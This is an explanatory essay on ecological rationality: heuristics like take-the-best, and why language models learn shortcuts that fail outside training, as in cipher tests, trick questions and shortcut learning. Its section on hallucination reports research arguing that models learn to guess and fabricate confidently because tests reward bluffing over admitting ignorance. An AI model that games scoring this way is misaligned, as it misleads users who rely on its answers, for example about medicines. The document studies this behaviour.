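# Ecological Rationality and the Failure of Learned Shortcuts in Language Models

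## How a rule of thumb fits an environment

Ecological rationality is the study of when simple decision rules succeed because they fit the structure of an environment. A rule is ecologically rational to the degree that it succeeds in a given environment for this reason. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1990s to explain how people and animals choose well with little time and incomplete knowledge. It also applies to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants. During training, a model learns decision rules that work on the training material, but some of them fail elsewhere. Researchers disagree about how to interpret these failures. Some hold that they follow from the problem the model was trained to solve, while others consider them faults that better training removes. Sceptics reply that calling them a "mismatch" between rule and environment only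 renames them.

### Simon's two-sided account

In the 1950s the American social scientist Herbert Simon attacked economists' assumption that a decision-maker knows every option, foresees every consequence and picks the best. He wanted a theory of choice for organisms with limited information and computing power, living in particular kinds of environment. He called this programme bounded rationality, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* surveys the work that followed.

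Limits on the mind explain why nobody computes the best move in chess, but not why people who skip the computation so often do well anyway. Simon looked for that explanation in the environment, which may have properties that let an organism make choices in a simpler way. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2021), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, take this claim as the starting point of their field. For a long time it attracted less attention than the claim about limits. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, complain that mainstream cognitive science neglected it, and that even Simon sometimes did.

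Simon's best-known illustration is an ant crossing a beach. The ant's path twists and doubles back, but much of the complexity comes from the ridges and pebbles, and a fairly simple ant could produce it. However, *Models of Environment* (2016), a chapter on Simon's method, points out that an organism's inner architecture limits how far it can adapt and stays the same from one environment to the next, so explanations of behaviour in any environment should include it. Someone who had watched the ant on only one beach would have trouble telling which bends in the path were due to the ant.

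Hertwig and colleagues use "heuristic" to mean a strategy that ignores part of the available information in order to decide faster, with less effort or, surprisingly, more accurately. For example, when a ball is already high in the air, a baseball outfielder can fix their gaze on it, start running, and adjust their speed so that the angle of gaze stays constant. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) explain in *Homo Heuristicus* that a player who does this ignores the ball's speed, its spin and the wind, and still ends up where it comes down. If the ball has only just left the bat, the rule fails, and the player must change the third step and run so that the image of the ball rises at a constant rate. The player and the goal are the same in both cases, so whether the rule is a good one depends on the phase of the flight in which the player uses it.

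### Consistency or success

In much of decision theory, the standard for a choice is consistency with the chooser's other choices and beliefs. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should prefer tea to water, and the probabilities they assign should obey the laws of probability. Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, argues that this standard applies only in what the statistician Leonard Savage called small worlds, such as a lottery, where the decision-maker can list every possible future state and consequence. Savage's examples of situations that are not small worlds were chess, which has about 10¹²⁰ possible games, and a picnic, where nobody can list everything that might happen.

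If consistency mattered a great deal in ordinary life, inconsistent people should be worse off. Gigerenzer and two colleagues searched the literature for evidence that they are. In more than 100 studies of people whose preferences ran in a circle, the researchers found nobody whom others had repeatedly exploited because of it. They also found more than 1,000 articles on preference reversals, in which people rank two options one way when choosing and the other way when naming a price, but only four had tested whether the reversals left people worse off. The result is therefore weaker than it first sounds, and Gigerenzer concedes that a lack of evidence for harm does not show that there is none.

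The ecological standard for a rule of thumb is how well it works in the world. Todd and Gigerenzer judge a rule by its accuracy, its speed and how little information it needs, and they accept results that break a law of logic.

This puts them at odds with the heuristics-and-biases programme, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began in the 1970s. Kahneman and Tversky gave people puzzles and compared their answers with a norm from logic or probability theory. In one puzzle, 85 per cent of a city's cabs are Green and 15 per cent Blue, and a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time says that the cab in an accident was Blue. The typical answer is that there is an 80 per cent chance the cab was Blue. Bayes' rule gives (0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2), or about 41 per cent. Kahneman and Tversky attributed the gap to neglect of the base rate, the share of Blue cabs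 in the city. Critics have replied that the puzzle has no single right answer without a theory of how witnesses testify. An ecological researcher would instead ask in which environments people who trust witnesses and ignore base rates end up with accurate beliefs.

The dispute between Gigerenzer and Kahneman and Tversky affects how researchers test a rule of thumb, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Kahneman and Tversky thought it was about words. Researchers who judge a rule by probability theory can find an error by working through one puzzle on paper, whereas those who judge it by its success have to describe an environment and then measure how well the rule works there.

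### Take-the-best

*Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) introduced take-the-best, the heuristic that psychologists have studied most closely in this way. It is a rule for deciding which of two options scores higher on something the decision-maker cannot observe directly, such as a city's population. The decision-maker infers the answer from cues, which are features of the situation. Each cue has the value 1 if it points to a high score and 0 if it does not. The rule has three steps.

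1. Search: take the cue with the highest validity among those not yet tried, and look up its value for both options.
2. Stop: if one option has a 1 and the other does not, stop searching. If the cue does not separate them, go back to step 1.
3. Decide: choose the option with the 1.

If no cue favours either option, the decision-maker guesses. A cue's validity is the share of right inferences among the pairs in which it favours one option. It is v = R / (R + W), where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong inferences made from that cue alone.

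Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, show the rule at work on the rate of homelessness in American cities. Rent control is the best of six cues, with a validity of 0.90; a low vacancy rate comes next. Los Angeles has rent control and Chicago does not, so the rule picks Los Angeles, correctly. Chicago and New Orleans both lack it, so the decision passes to the vacancy rate, which points to Chicago, again correctly. Los Angeles and New York agree on the first five cues and differ only on the last. Chicago against New York goes wrong. New York has rent control, so the rule picks New York, although Chicago had 6,618 homeless people per million inhabitants and New York 5,024. The sixth cue, public housing, favours Chicago, but nobody who follows the rule gets that far. (Adding up all six cues would have picked New York as well, by five to four.)

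An alternative to take-the-best is to give each cue a weight and add up the weighted values. Suppose that option A has the cue values 1, 0, 0 and option B has 0, 1, 1, with the most valid cue first. Take-the-best checks only the first cue and chooses A, which has the higher value. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, a weighted sum also chooses A, by 4 points to 3. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, it chooses B, by 5 points to 4, while take-the-best still chooses A.

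The difference lies in whether the later cues can outvote an earlier one. They cannot if every weight is larger than the sum of all the weights after it:

w₁ > w₂ + w₃ + …, w₂ > w₃ + w₄ + …, and so on.

Psychologists call such weights noncompensatory. The series 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 4, 2, 1 are examples, but 4, 3, 2 is not, because 3 + 2 is more than 4. Cues on which the options agree add the same amount to both sides. The first cue on which they differ gives one option a lead equal to that cue's weight, and even if every later cue favours the other option, the later weights add up to less than that lead. So when the best-fitting weights have this pattern and the same order as the validities, adding up the weighted cues leads to the same choice as take-the-best on every pair.

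### Why ignoring information can help

That result covers only some environments. Gigerenzer and colleagues found noncompensatory weights in only 4 of 20 real data sets, yet take-the-best did well on average across all 20, so something besides noncompensatory weights must contribute to its performance.

The 20 data sets come from a comparison that Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein published in 1999. The sets ranged from 11 to 395 objects and from 3 to 19 cues, and the things to predict included house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall, obesity at the age of 18 and drop-out rates in Chicago high schools. For homelessness, the researchers drew half of 50 cities at random, worked out the order of the cues from all pairs in that half, and tested the order on the other half. Take-the-best had three competitors. Multiple regression computes the weights that best fit the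 known cases. Dawes's rule, also known as tallying, counts the cues for and against and ignores weights. The Minimalist heuristic works like take-the-best but tries the cues in random order. Todd and Gigerenzer give these averages:

| Strategy | Cues used | Correct on known cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Dawes's rule (tallying) | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
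| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression was the best method on the cases it had already processed, but it lost nine percentage points on new ones, while take-the-best lost four. On new cases, take-the-best beat tallying by only two points and regression by three. But Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that when the group presented these results in talks, experienced decision theorists guessed that take-the-best would trail regression by five to ten points. The design probably helped the simple rules. In the homelessness data, the researchers had converted five of the six cues from ordinary numbers to high or low by splitting them at the median, which discarded detail that regression could have used.

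The explanation comes from statistics. Imagine a method that learns from a sample of cases, and imagine repeating the exercise with many different samples of the same size. The method's bias is the gap between its average answer over all those samples and the truth. Its variance is the scatter of the answers from one sample to the next. For squared errors,

total error = bias² + variance + noise,

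where noise is the part that no method can predict. A method with no bias at all can still do badly, if what it learns depends heavily on which cases happened to be in its one sample.

Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to random samples of 30 days from London's daily temperatures in 2000. More flexible curves matched the sampled days better, but a fairly stiff curve, a polynomial of degree 4, best predicted the other days. They then invented a place whose true temperature pattern was a polynomial of degree 3. With 30 noisy observations, a degree-2 curve predicted temperatures better than a degree-10 curve, even though only the degree-10 curve could reproduce the true pattern with enough data. The degree-10 curve did worse because it also fitted the noise in the sample.

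Take-the-best makes a similar simplification. It orders cues by validity and ignores the dependencies between them, although a second cue may add little once someone knows the first. A more careful procedure would recompute each cue's validity given the cues before it, or try every possible order and keep the best. Gigerenzer and colleagues report a test of the best order with 83 German cities and nine cues, averaged over 100 random splits into halves. The order that was optimal in the first half predicted the second half less accurately than the order by validity did.

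In 2003 Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with a three-layer neural network and several other learning methods on judging city sizes. Take-the-best matched or beat them when the training sample held no more than 40 per cent of the cities, but fell behind with larger samples. Henry Brighton later found that the test had included the training cities, which favours methods that memorise. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, take-the-best was ahead at every sample size when the methods were tested only on unseen cities. Take-the-best therefore did well against a small network trained on a few dozen examples, but this is little evidence of how it would compare with a network that learns from trillions of words.

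Noncompensatory weights guarantee that take-the-best can express the right decisions, but not that someone will learn the right order of cues from a small sample. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment with noncompensatory, uncorrelated cues, where take-the-best has no bias. A version of the rule that takes dependencies between cues into account still predicted better than plain take-the-best there. Plain take-the-best won in another artificial environment, where all the cues tracked the answer closely but separated different numbers of pairs. Variance made the difference in both environments.

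The other limit is that the formula adds up squared errors, while a choice between two cities is either right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that bias and variance are multiplied for errors of that kind. The formula explains why a biased rule can win, but it isn't suitable for breaking down the percentages in the table.

### Which features of an environment matter

Researchers have by now tied the success of simple rules to a number of measurable features. Four of them come up again and again.

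- How well the available cues predict the answer at all. The more uncertain the answer, the better simple rules hold up against complex ones. Early studies found tallying competitive with regression when a linear formula could account for no more than half of the variation.
- How many cases the decision-maker has to learn from. When cases are few, variance is the larger danger. An investor who splits money equally among N funds needs no past data whatever, and in one comparison none of 14 optimising methods, each with ten years of stock prices, consistently earned better returns.
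- How far the cues repeat one another. If they are highly correlated, the later cues mostly confirm the first, and stopping early loses little.
- How the weights are spread. If they fall off steeply, one good cue can settle the matter. If they are of similar size, several weak cues together can overrule a strong one, and a method that adds them up has the advantage.

The number of available cues also matters. Giving each of eight objects a different profile takes at least three yes-or-no cues, because 2³ = 8, and for N objects it takes at least log₂ N. Gigerenzer and colleagues call information scarce when there are no more cues than this minimum. They show by exhaustive counting that when information is scarce, take-the-best beats tallying in most environments with fewer than 1,000 objects. When cues are plentiful, tallying does better, and it would make no mistakes if every possible imperfect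 cue were available. Hertwig and colleagues add other relevant conditions, including the number of options and how far apart they are, the variance of the outcomes, whether the cues are linearly related to the answer, and whether one option is at least as good as the others in every respect. No single rule suits all of these conditions, which leaves open how anyone picks the right rule for a given situation.

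So far this section has described environments that don't change while someone decides. The philosopher Kim Sterelny objected that simple rules would fail against competitors who respond: "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another." Hertwig and colleagues answer that rivals make outcomes harder to predict, and that simple rules do comparatively well when predictability is low. That seems right for erratic rivals, but it is less convincing for an opponent who has worked out which cue someone relies on and can fake it.

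### From people to trained models

Applying the theory to a language model requires defining the model's environment. The model is a network with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pre-training, developers adjust the parameters so that the network predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. In post-training, they train the model further on examples of good behaviour, or reward it for results they want, such as computer code that passes its tests. The model's training environment is everything that shaped it during these stages, including the data, the objectives and rewards, and any simulated settings in which it practised. Its deployment environment consists of the tasks, tools, users and conditions it encounters in use.

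Many language models now work as agents, which pursue a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and reading the results. The harness is the software that connects the model to its tools and runs this loop of action and observation. It is not obvious whether the harness belongs to the organism or the environment in Simon's account. Simon warned that part of what a theorist treats as the environment may lie inside the organism's skin. The opposite can happen with an agent, since customers see the harness as part of the product even though it lies outside the model. The harness counts as environment here because a developer can replace it without changing any of the model's parameters.

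Suppose a model trains on questions with two possible answers, and the longer answer is right in 80 per cent of them. Length is then a cue with a validity of 0.8, and a model that has learned to prefer the longer answer has a heuristic that fits its training environment. This heuristic is also a shortcut, which is a learned heuristic that relies on a regularity in the training data that the task does not guarantee. If the wrong answer is longer as often as the right one in a new set of questions, the cue's validity drops to 0.5 and the heuristic does no better than chance.

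Machine-learning researchers call it distribution shift when the cases in deployment differ statistically from those in training. A shift does not always hurt performance. If an exam has more chemistry and less history than the training questions, a model that picks the longer answer will keep its score as long as that answer is still right four times out of five. The narrower term "mismatch" means a difference between the training and deployment environments that makes a learned strategy less successful.

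The results on take-the-best offer limited reassurance about shortcuts in a changing environment. Todd and Gigerenzer argue that simple rules keep working through moderate changes because important cues tend to stay important; April, for example, is rainy in northern places year after year. That assumption is in doubt for shortcuts, and the 20 data sets do not test it, because the new cases came from the same population as the old ones. The 71 per cent in the table measures how well take-the-best does on other cities at the same time, not how well it would do after many cities had repealed rent control. A rule that stops at one cue also has no second cue to fall back on if the first stops being reliable.

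The analogy is also loose in other ways. A person who stops after one cue saves effort, but a large network does roughly the same amount of computation for each word it reads, whether or not the word affects its answer. Relying on a single cue therefore saves the network nothing, so any shortcuts it learns must have another explanation. A model "ignores" information only in the sense that its answer stays the same when the information changes. The statistical case for simplicity does not transfer directly either. Take-the-best keeps its variance low by estimating very little from the data, whereas large networks often predict new cases well despite having enough parameters to memorise much of their training data.

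The largest difference is that psychologists wrote take-the-best down before they tested it, whereas researchers have to infer a model's heuristics, mostly from its behaviour, which may not be enough to identify them. With the weights 4, 2 and 1 used earlier, a model that adds up three yes-or-no cues and a model that stops at the first cue that separates the options will give the same answer to every question that uses only those cues. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a new kind of question, for instance one with graded cues, in which option A is barely ahead on the first cue and option B is far ahead on the other two.

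## The view that failures follow from what a model was trained to do

Several heuristics can explain the same answers, so some researchers start from the training instead. They ask what problem the developers trained a model to solve, work out which strategies would solve it well, and look for tasks on which those strategies should fail. On this account, a model's strange mistakes come from the same strategies that made it successful in training.

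*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) made an early and detailed case for this approach. Autoregression is the prediction of each word from the words before it, and the "embers" are traces of that training that remain when people use the model for something else. Testers at the time often gave models tasks used to judge people, such as university entrance exams. McCoy and colleagues objected that these tests show what models have in common with people but miss weaknesses that people do not share. For example, someone who can decode one message in a simple cipher can usually decode any other, so a tester used to testing people would be unlikely to check whether a model's success depends on how ordinary the message is.

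### From the training problem to a strategy

The method comes from cognitive science. In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson characterised the problem a mind solves by its goal, its environment and its computational limits. McCoy and colleagues look for the same three things in a language model. The goal is to predict the next word, and the environment is text from the internet, including computer code. The limits come from the model's architecture, the transformer, which is the type of neural network used in most language models. Because a neural network learns statistical regularities, one trained with this goal and data learns the regularities of word sequences online.

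Biologists reason this way about animals. Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird, buries thousands of seeds a year and has to find them again months later, so biologists expect it to have a good memory for places. In tests of spatial memory, it does beat the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on buried seeds.

The same reasoning can explain failures. A taste for fatty food helped people when fat was scarce but harms them where doughnuts are cheap. The mammalian body evolved for walking on four legs, and holding the spine upright strains the lower back. McCoy and colleagues compare the first case to a change in a model's data and the second to a change in its task. Their example for the architecture is the blind spot, the part of the retina where the optic nerve leaves the eye. This example fits less well, because no change in conditions made the blind spot a problem. They accept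 that explanations of this kind can mislead, as critics of adaptationist biology have long argued, and they do not expect a model's goals to explain all of its properties.

From the training problem they derived three predictions:

1. A model will do better on a common task than on a rare one, even if the rare one is no more complex.
2. It will do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even if the task has only one right answer.
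3. The probability of the input will matter too, but less.

The first prediction follows from practice, since a model sees more examples of common tasks. The second is less obvious.

### Why probability affects a task with one right answer

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Rot-13, which people use on internet forums to hide spoilers, shifts each letter 13 places. Every coded message has exactly one solution, and counting back 13 letters works equally well whether the hidden word is common or rare.

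A next-word predictor approaches the message differently. Its task is to find the most probable output given the input, and by Bayes' rule

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate solution accounts for the coded message, and the second measures how common the candidate is as text, regardless of the message. If a network had learned the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong solution, so the second would have no influence. But a network that has learned the cipher from examples can only estimate the first factor, and its estimate for a wrong solution is seldom exactly zero.

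One of the test sentences was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" Suppose the network estimates the first factor at 0.9 for "owl" and 0.05 for "own", and that "own" is a thousand times as likely to end such a sentence. The product for "own" is then larger by a ratio of 50 to 0.9, so the model outputs "own". GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, made this mistake. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a network's answers should look as if it computed the two factors separately, not that it actually does so.

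The model makes the opposite error from people in the cab puzzle, who neglected a base rate they should have used. It relies on a base rate even though the evidence already settles the question. Relying on the base rate is still good policy for a decoder that sometimes misreads letters. Most messages that people encode are ordinary sentences, so changing an improbable word to a probable one usually removes an error. The heuristic is therefore ecologically rational on ordinary messages, though it fails on odd ones.

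### Eleven tasks for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

McCoy and colleagues tested the predictions on the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The eleven tasks were shift ciphers, a keyboard cipher, Pig Latin, reversing a sentence, swapping articles with the words before them, forming acronyms, counting, sorting, multiplication, applying a linear function and giving people's birthdays. To vary sentence probability, the researchers took 100 sentences from an online news service, made a second set by replacing some words with unlikely ones, and made a third by shuffling the words of the second. They estimated how common a task was from public collections of web text, because OpenAI had not released its training data.

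The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in the clearest comparisons.

| Task | More probable case | Less probable case |
|---|---|---|
| *The task varies* | | |
| Decode a shift cipher | shift of 3: 76% | shift of 2: 2% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | commonest variant: 42% | rare variant: 23% |
| Sort words | alphabetical order: 80% | reverse order: 32% |
| Apply a linear function | × 9/5, + 32: 33% | × 7/5, + 31: 0% |
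| *The answer varies* | | |
| Decode rot-13 | ordinary sentence: 51% | shuffled words: 13% |
| Reverse the order of words | ordinary sentence: 97% | shuffled words: 53% |
| Form an acronym | common word: 76% | rare word: 67% |
| *The input varies* | | |
| Encode in rot-13 | ordinary sentence: 21% | shuffled words: 11% |
| Give a birthday | much-mentioned person: 99% | little-mentioned person: 23% |

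GPT-4's results on shift ciphers are hard to explain by the difficulty of the task, since anyone who can count back one letter or three can also count back two. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common shifts online, and under 3 per cent with any of the other 22. Frequency does not explain everything, though, since GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, which is by far the most common in the web text.

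The linear functions show a similar pattern. Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and web pages contain many such pairs of numbers, while the other function has no special use. Sorting provided a check on the explanation, because web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order but mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both directions, with 82 and 80 per cent correct.

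The Pig Latin figures are based on less data. Pig Latin is a children's game that moves the first consonants of a word to its end and adds "ay". Its variants differ in how they treat words that begin with a vowel, and in one large text collection the researchers found only 68 mentions of the most common variant and 8 of the rarest. For a cleaner test, they invented "Boar Etruscan", which adds "uv" instead of "ay". GPT-4 translated 39 per cent of sentences correctly into Pig Latin and 13 per cent into Boar Etruscan.

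The models' wrong answers are more distinctive evidence of next-word prediction than their better performance on common tasks, because people are also better at what they have practised. In one test, the researchers replaced one word of an ordinary sentence with a similar but implausible word and encoded the result in rot-13. Both models restored the plausible sentence more often than they gave the correct one. The theory had predicted both that they would make a mistake and which mistake it would be. When GPT-4 had hardly learned a cipher, it sometimes answered with famous quotations unrelated to the input. Given a message encoded with a shift of 10, it once produced the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

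Rot-13 offers another check because encoding and decoding are the same operation, since shifting by 13 twice restores the original text. Yet GPT-4 correctly decoded 51 per cent of ordinary sentences and encoded only 21 per cent. Decoding produces English, while encoding produces strings of letters that almost never occur in text.

The results on inputs were weaker. The probability of the input made no significant difference to GPT-4 in three of the first four tasks where the researchers varied it, and in counting it sometimes had a small effect opposite to the one predicted. Birthdays were the exception, as expected, because no rule leads from a name to a date, so the date has to have been in the model's training data.

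McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some cases are harder for a model than others, not that the harder ones are beyond it. They used simple prompts without instructions to work step by step, although they knew that such instructions can raise accuracy considerably. They also noticed that GPT-4 reversed sentences much better in its chat version than through the API they had used. The figures therefore describe two old models under one kind of prompt. The same group has since retested the predictions on a model that reasons at length before answering.

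### Guessing as an adaptation to the grader

McCoy and colleagues left post-training aside, conjecturing that next-word prediction shapes a model more, because that phase is much longer. But next-word prediction only partly explains why, in the birthday test, GPT-4 gave a wrong date when it could have said that it didn't know. Jacques Hanegraaf was born on 14 December 1960, for example, and GPT-4 answered 16 November 1960.

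In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) try to explain both the wrong date and the failure to abstain. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. For pre-training, the first phase of training, they extend a result from Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only one by one. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The share of facts seen once is used to estimate how much the data left out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

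The bound assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. The bound does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, but it would predict text poorly.

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, and Kalai and colleagues blame grading for its failure to do so. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Suppose a model's best answer has a 30 per cent chance of being right. The expected scores are

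- guess: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3
- "I don't know": 0.

Guessing is better, and it would still be better at a 1 per cent chance. If a wrong answer costs one point, the scores become

- guess: 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4
- "I don't know": 0.

The model should now abstain, because with a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above one half. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) points makes guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of t. A threshold of 90 per cent therefore requires a penalty of nine points.

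The scoring rule can have a large effect on a ranking. Two models might both know the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and have a 30 per cent chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. The first abstains on those 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets about 12 right and scores about 72, but also gives about 28 false answers. If each false answer loses a point, the first model still scores 60 and the second falls to about 44.

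Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in exams. Students also learn outside school, where a confident mistake can be embarrassing, but developers judge language models mainly by exams. In this report's terms, guessing is a heuristic that fits how models are graded but not how they are used. Someone who asks about a drug's side effects may be harmed far more by an invented answer than by being told that the model doesn't know.

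The calculation is sound, but it only shows how best to score on a test. It explains how models behave only if developers train or select models for such scores. Kalai and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence. They examined ten widely used tests and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an admission of ignorance may still score below a flawed answer. They also reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. This change is consistent with a pressure towards overconfidence, but it does not show that test grading was the cause.

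"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that testers state the penalty for mistakes in the instructions, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75 per cent confident because a mistake loses three points. (The paper prints a penalty of two for this threshold, but its own formula gives three.) Training on scores of this kind should make models abstain more if they guess because guessing has raised their scores, but it will help little if they cannot tell what they know from what they don't. The paper does not train two models under different grading and compare how often each guesses, which would have tested the explanation directly.

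*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument about grading and adds that developers may also reward the wrong qualities during post-training. A model rewarded more for long, confident answers than for accurate ones will learn to fabricate in detail. Developers can also reduce guessing without changing the public tests. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research for a general audience, reports that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than earlier models, though the problem remained.

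### Which distinctions a next-word predictor must keep

The studies of ciphers and grading concern which answers training favours. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) uses a set of theorems to answer the more abstract question of what a model has to represent to predict text well. A task ecology is the collection of contexts in which a model has to predict the next word, weighted by how often each occurs. The text reflects an underlying state of the world, and a model can either keep two states apart or merge them by treating them alike.

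A program's delete command might either move files to a bin or erase them for good. The manual shows which, and the two versions are equally common. A model merges the versions if it makes the same predictions whichever manual it has read. In most text about the program, the next word does not depend on the version, so merging does not make the predictions worse. But when someone asks whether a deleted file can be recovered, the next word might be "yes" with probability 0.9 for one version and 0.1 for the other. A model that merges the versions can then do no better than give "yes" a probability of 0.5 in both cases.

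Dalla Riva's main theorem measures the cost of merging:

lowest achievable loss = unavoidable uncertainty + excess from merging.

Training is designed to reduce loss, the penalty for poor prediction. When a model merges states, its excess loss is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence among them, which measures how much their next-word probabilities differ and is zero only if those probabilities are identical. In the example, the excess is about 0.53 bits for each question about recovery. If one context in a thousand is such a question, the average excess is about 0.0005 bits per word, and if such questions never occur, it is zero. A model therefore reaches the lowest possible loss if and only if it keeps separate every pair of states that the training contexts distinguish.

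Under the theorem, a model could keep more distinctions than it needs without any loss. To predict failure, Dalla Riva adds a preference for simplicity and proves that the simplest of the best solutions keeps exactly the distinctions that the training text supports. If each bit of distinction carries a penalty β, a model should keep a distinction only if it improves prediction by more than the penalty. Telling two equally common states apart takes one bit, so in the example the model would merge them whenever β is above roughly 0.0005. In deployment, an agent that manages files may face the question of recovery every day, and it would then incur the full 0.53-bit loss each time.

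Another result is that no prompt can restore a distinction that is missing from a model with fixed parameters. "Missing" here means that the model's predictions are the same for both states in every possible context, which makes the result less surprising. A model may instead fail to use a distinction under one particular prompt, and extra reasoning may help with that. The cipher failures are probably of this second kind, because step-by-step instructions could not improve a model's decoding if the distinctions it needed were missing altogether.

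The theory treats post-training as a second task ecology. Suppose two states differ by 0.02 on Dalla Riva's measure of distance in the original text and by 0.42 in the post-training material, and that a model registers only differences above 0.10. If the new material makes up a share α of the mixture, the difference becomes 0.02(1 − α) + 0.42α, which exceeds 0.10 when α is above one fifth. In principle, a developer could calculate how much new material a model needs to register a distinction it had neglected. However, the formula treats the two kinds of material as one mixture, whereas post-training usually comes after training on the original text and can weaken what the model has already learned.

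Dalla Riva tested the idea on very small transformers trained on code in Lisp, a programming language that relies heavily on brackets. Models trained on code with every bracket removed could not distinguish code with balanced brackets from code with scrambled ones. The difference in how well they predicted the two was −0.002. It rose to 0.46 when a tenth of the training code that contained brackets kept them, and to 0.78 when all of it did. Nobody had labelled any code as balanced or unbalanced, so the models had learned the distinction from next-word prediction alone.

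The theorems assume a finite number of world states, fixed parameters and a model that makes ideal use of whatever it represents. They describe the best solution, which ordinary training may not find. Researchers don't yet know whether training has a strong enough bias toward simplicity to discard unneeded distinctions. For a commercial model, nobody can list the relevant world states or the training contexts, so the theory can at most suggest looking at differences that matter in deployment but seldom changed the next word in training. Some researchers have gone further and tried to make quantitative predictions about learned strategies.

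### Trick questions as a hostile environment

If a strategy fits its training environment, its failure elsewhere may reveal as much about the test as about the strategy. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, raise this point about questions that psychologists designed to mislead people. In one of the paper's questions, someone pays $1.40 for a potato and a camera, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, though 40 cents is the tempting answer. Another question asks which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid. The church is in Barcelona, so anyone who simply answers "Antoni Gaudí" has missed the error.

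The researchers wrote 150 new puzzles and 50 new questions with a false premise, so that models could not rely on answers they had seen. A 2022 version of GPT-3 gave the tempting answer to 80 per cent of the puzzles and 72 per cent of the questions, compared with 55 and 64 per cent for people.

Hagendorff and colleagues ask whether such answers are faults. They point out that, from the standpoint of ecological rationality, these tests create a "hostile" environment, built to mislead. People in conversation let small slips pass, because checking every phrase would interrupt the exchange. A model that names Gaudí without comment may be doing what most speakers would want. Hagendorff and colleagues also acknowledge that factual errors are a serious problem in language models, and they do not decide which consideration matters more.

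The defence is stronger for the church example than for the camera example. Overlooking a slip about Madrid can make a conversation smoother, but nobody benefits from a wrong price. For the camera, a defender can say only that subtracting one number from the other gives the right answer to most questions that look like this one. Whether that is good enough depends on how often trick questions come up in deployment and how much harm a mistake does, and the tests measure neither. Some users ask trick questions on purpose, and a false premise about the dose of a medicine matters more than one about a church.

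The same reservation applies to the cipher experiments. McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which the models would make errors because they needed errors to compare error rates. Someone who used GPT-4 to read spoilers on a forum would have seen accuracy close to 51 per cent, and hardly ever as low as 13 per cent.

However, a strategy's failure on a test designed to exploit it is excusable only if avoiding that failure would have meant doing worse elsewhere. Hagendorff and colleagues gave the same questions to GPT-4, which solved about 95 per cent of the puzzles and identified the false premise in 88 per cent of the other questions. GPT-4 was also more capable overall, so it is hard to argue that GPT-3's errors on these questions were necessary for doing well on ordinary ones.

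## The view that broader training and more reasoning remove shortcuts

Improvements like GPT-4's on trick questions are the main support for a rival view, which holds that a shortcut is simply a fault in which the model learned a different rule from the one its developers intended. On this view, a good enough learner with varied training and time to reason would learn the intended rule. That rule works wherever the task makes sense, so the model's deployment environment would not need to match its training environment. Few researchers defend the whole view in one place. It combines work on image recognition, the variety of training tasks, and models that reason before they answer.

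### A shortcut as the wrong solution

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, a star appeared at the top right or bottom left, and a moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers varied the positions, it did no better than chance, because it had learned to classify the objects by position rather than by shape.

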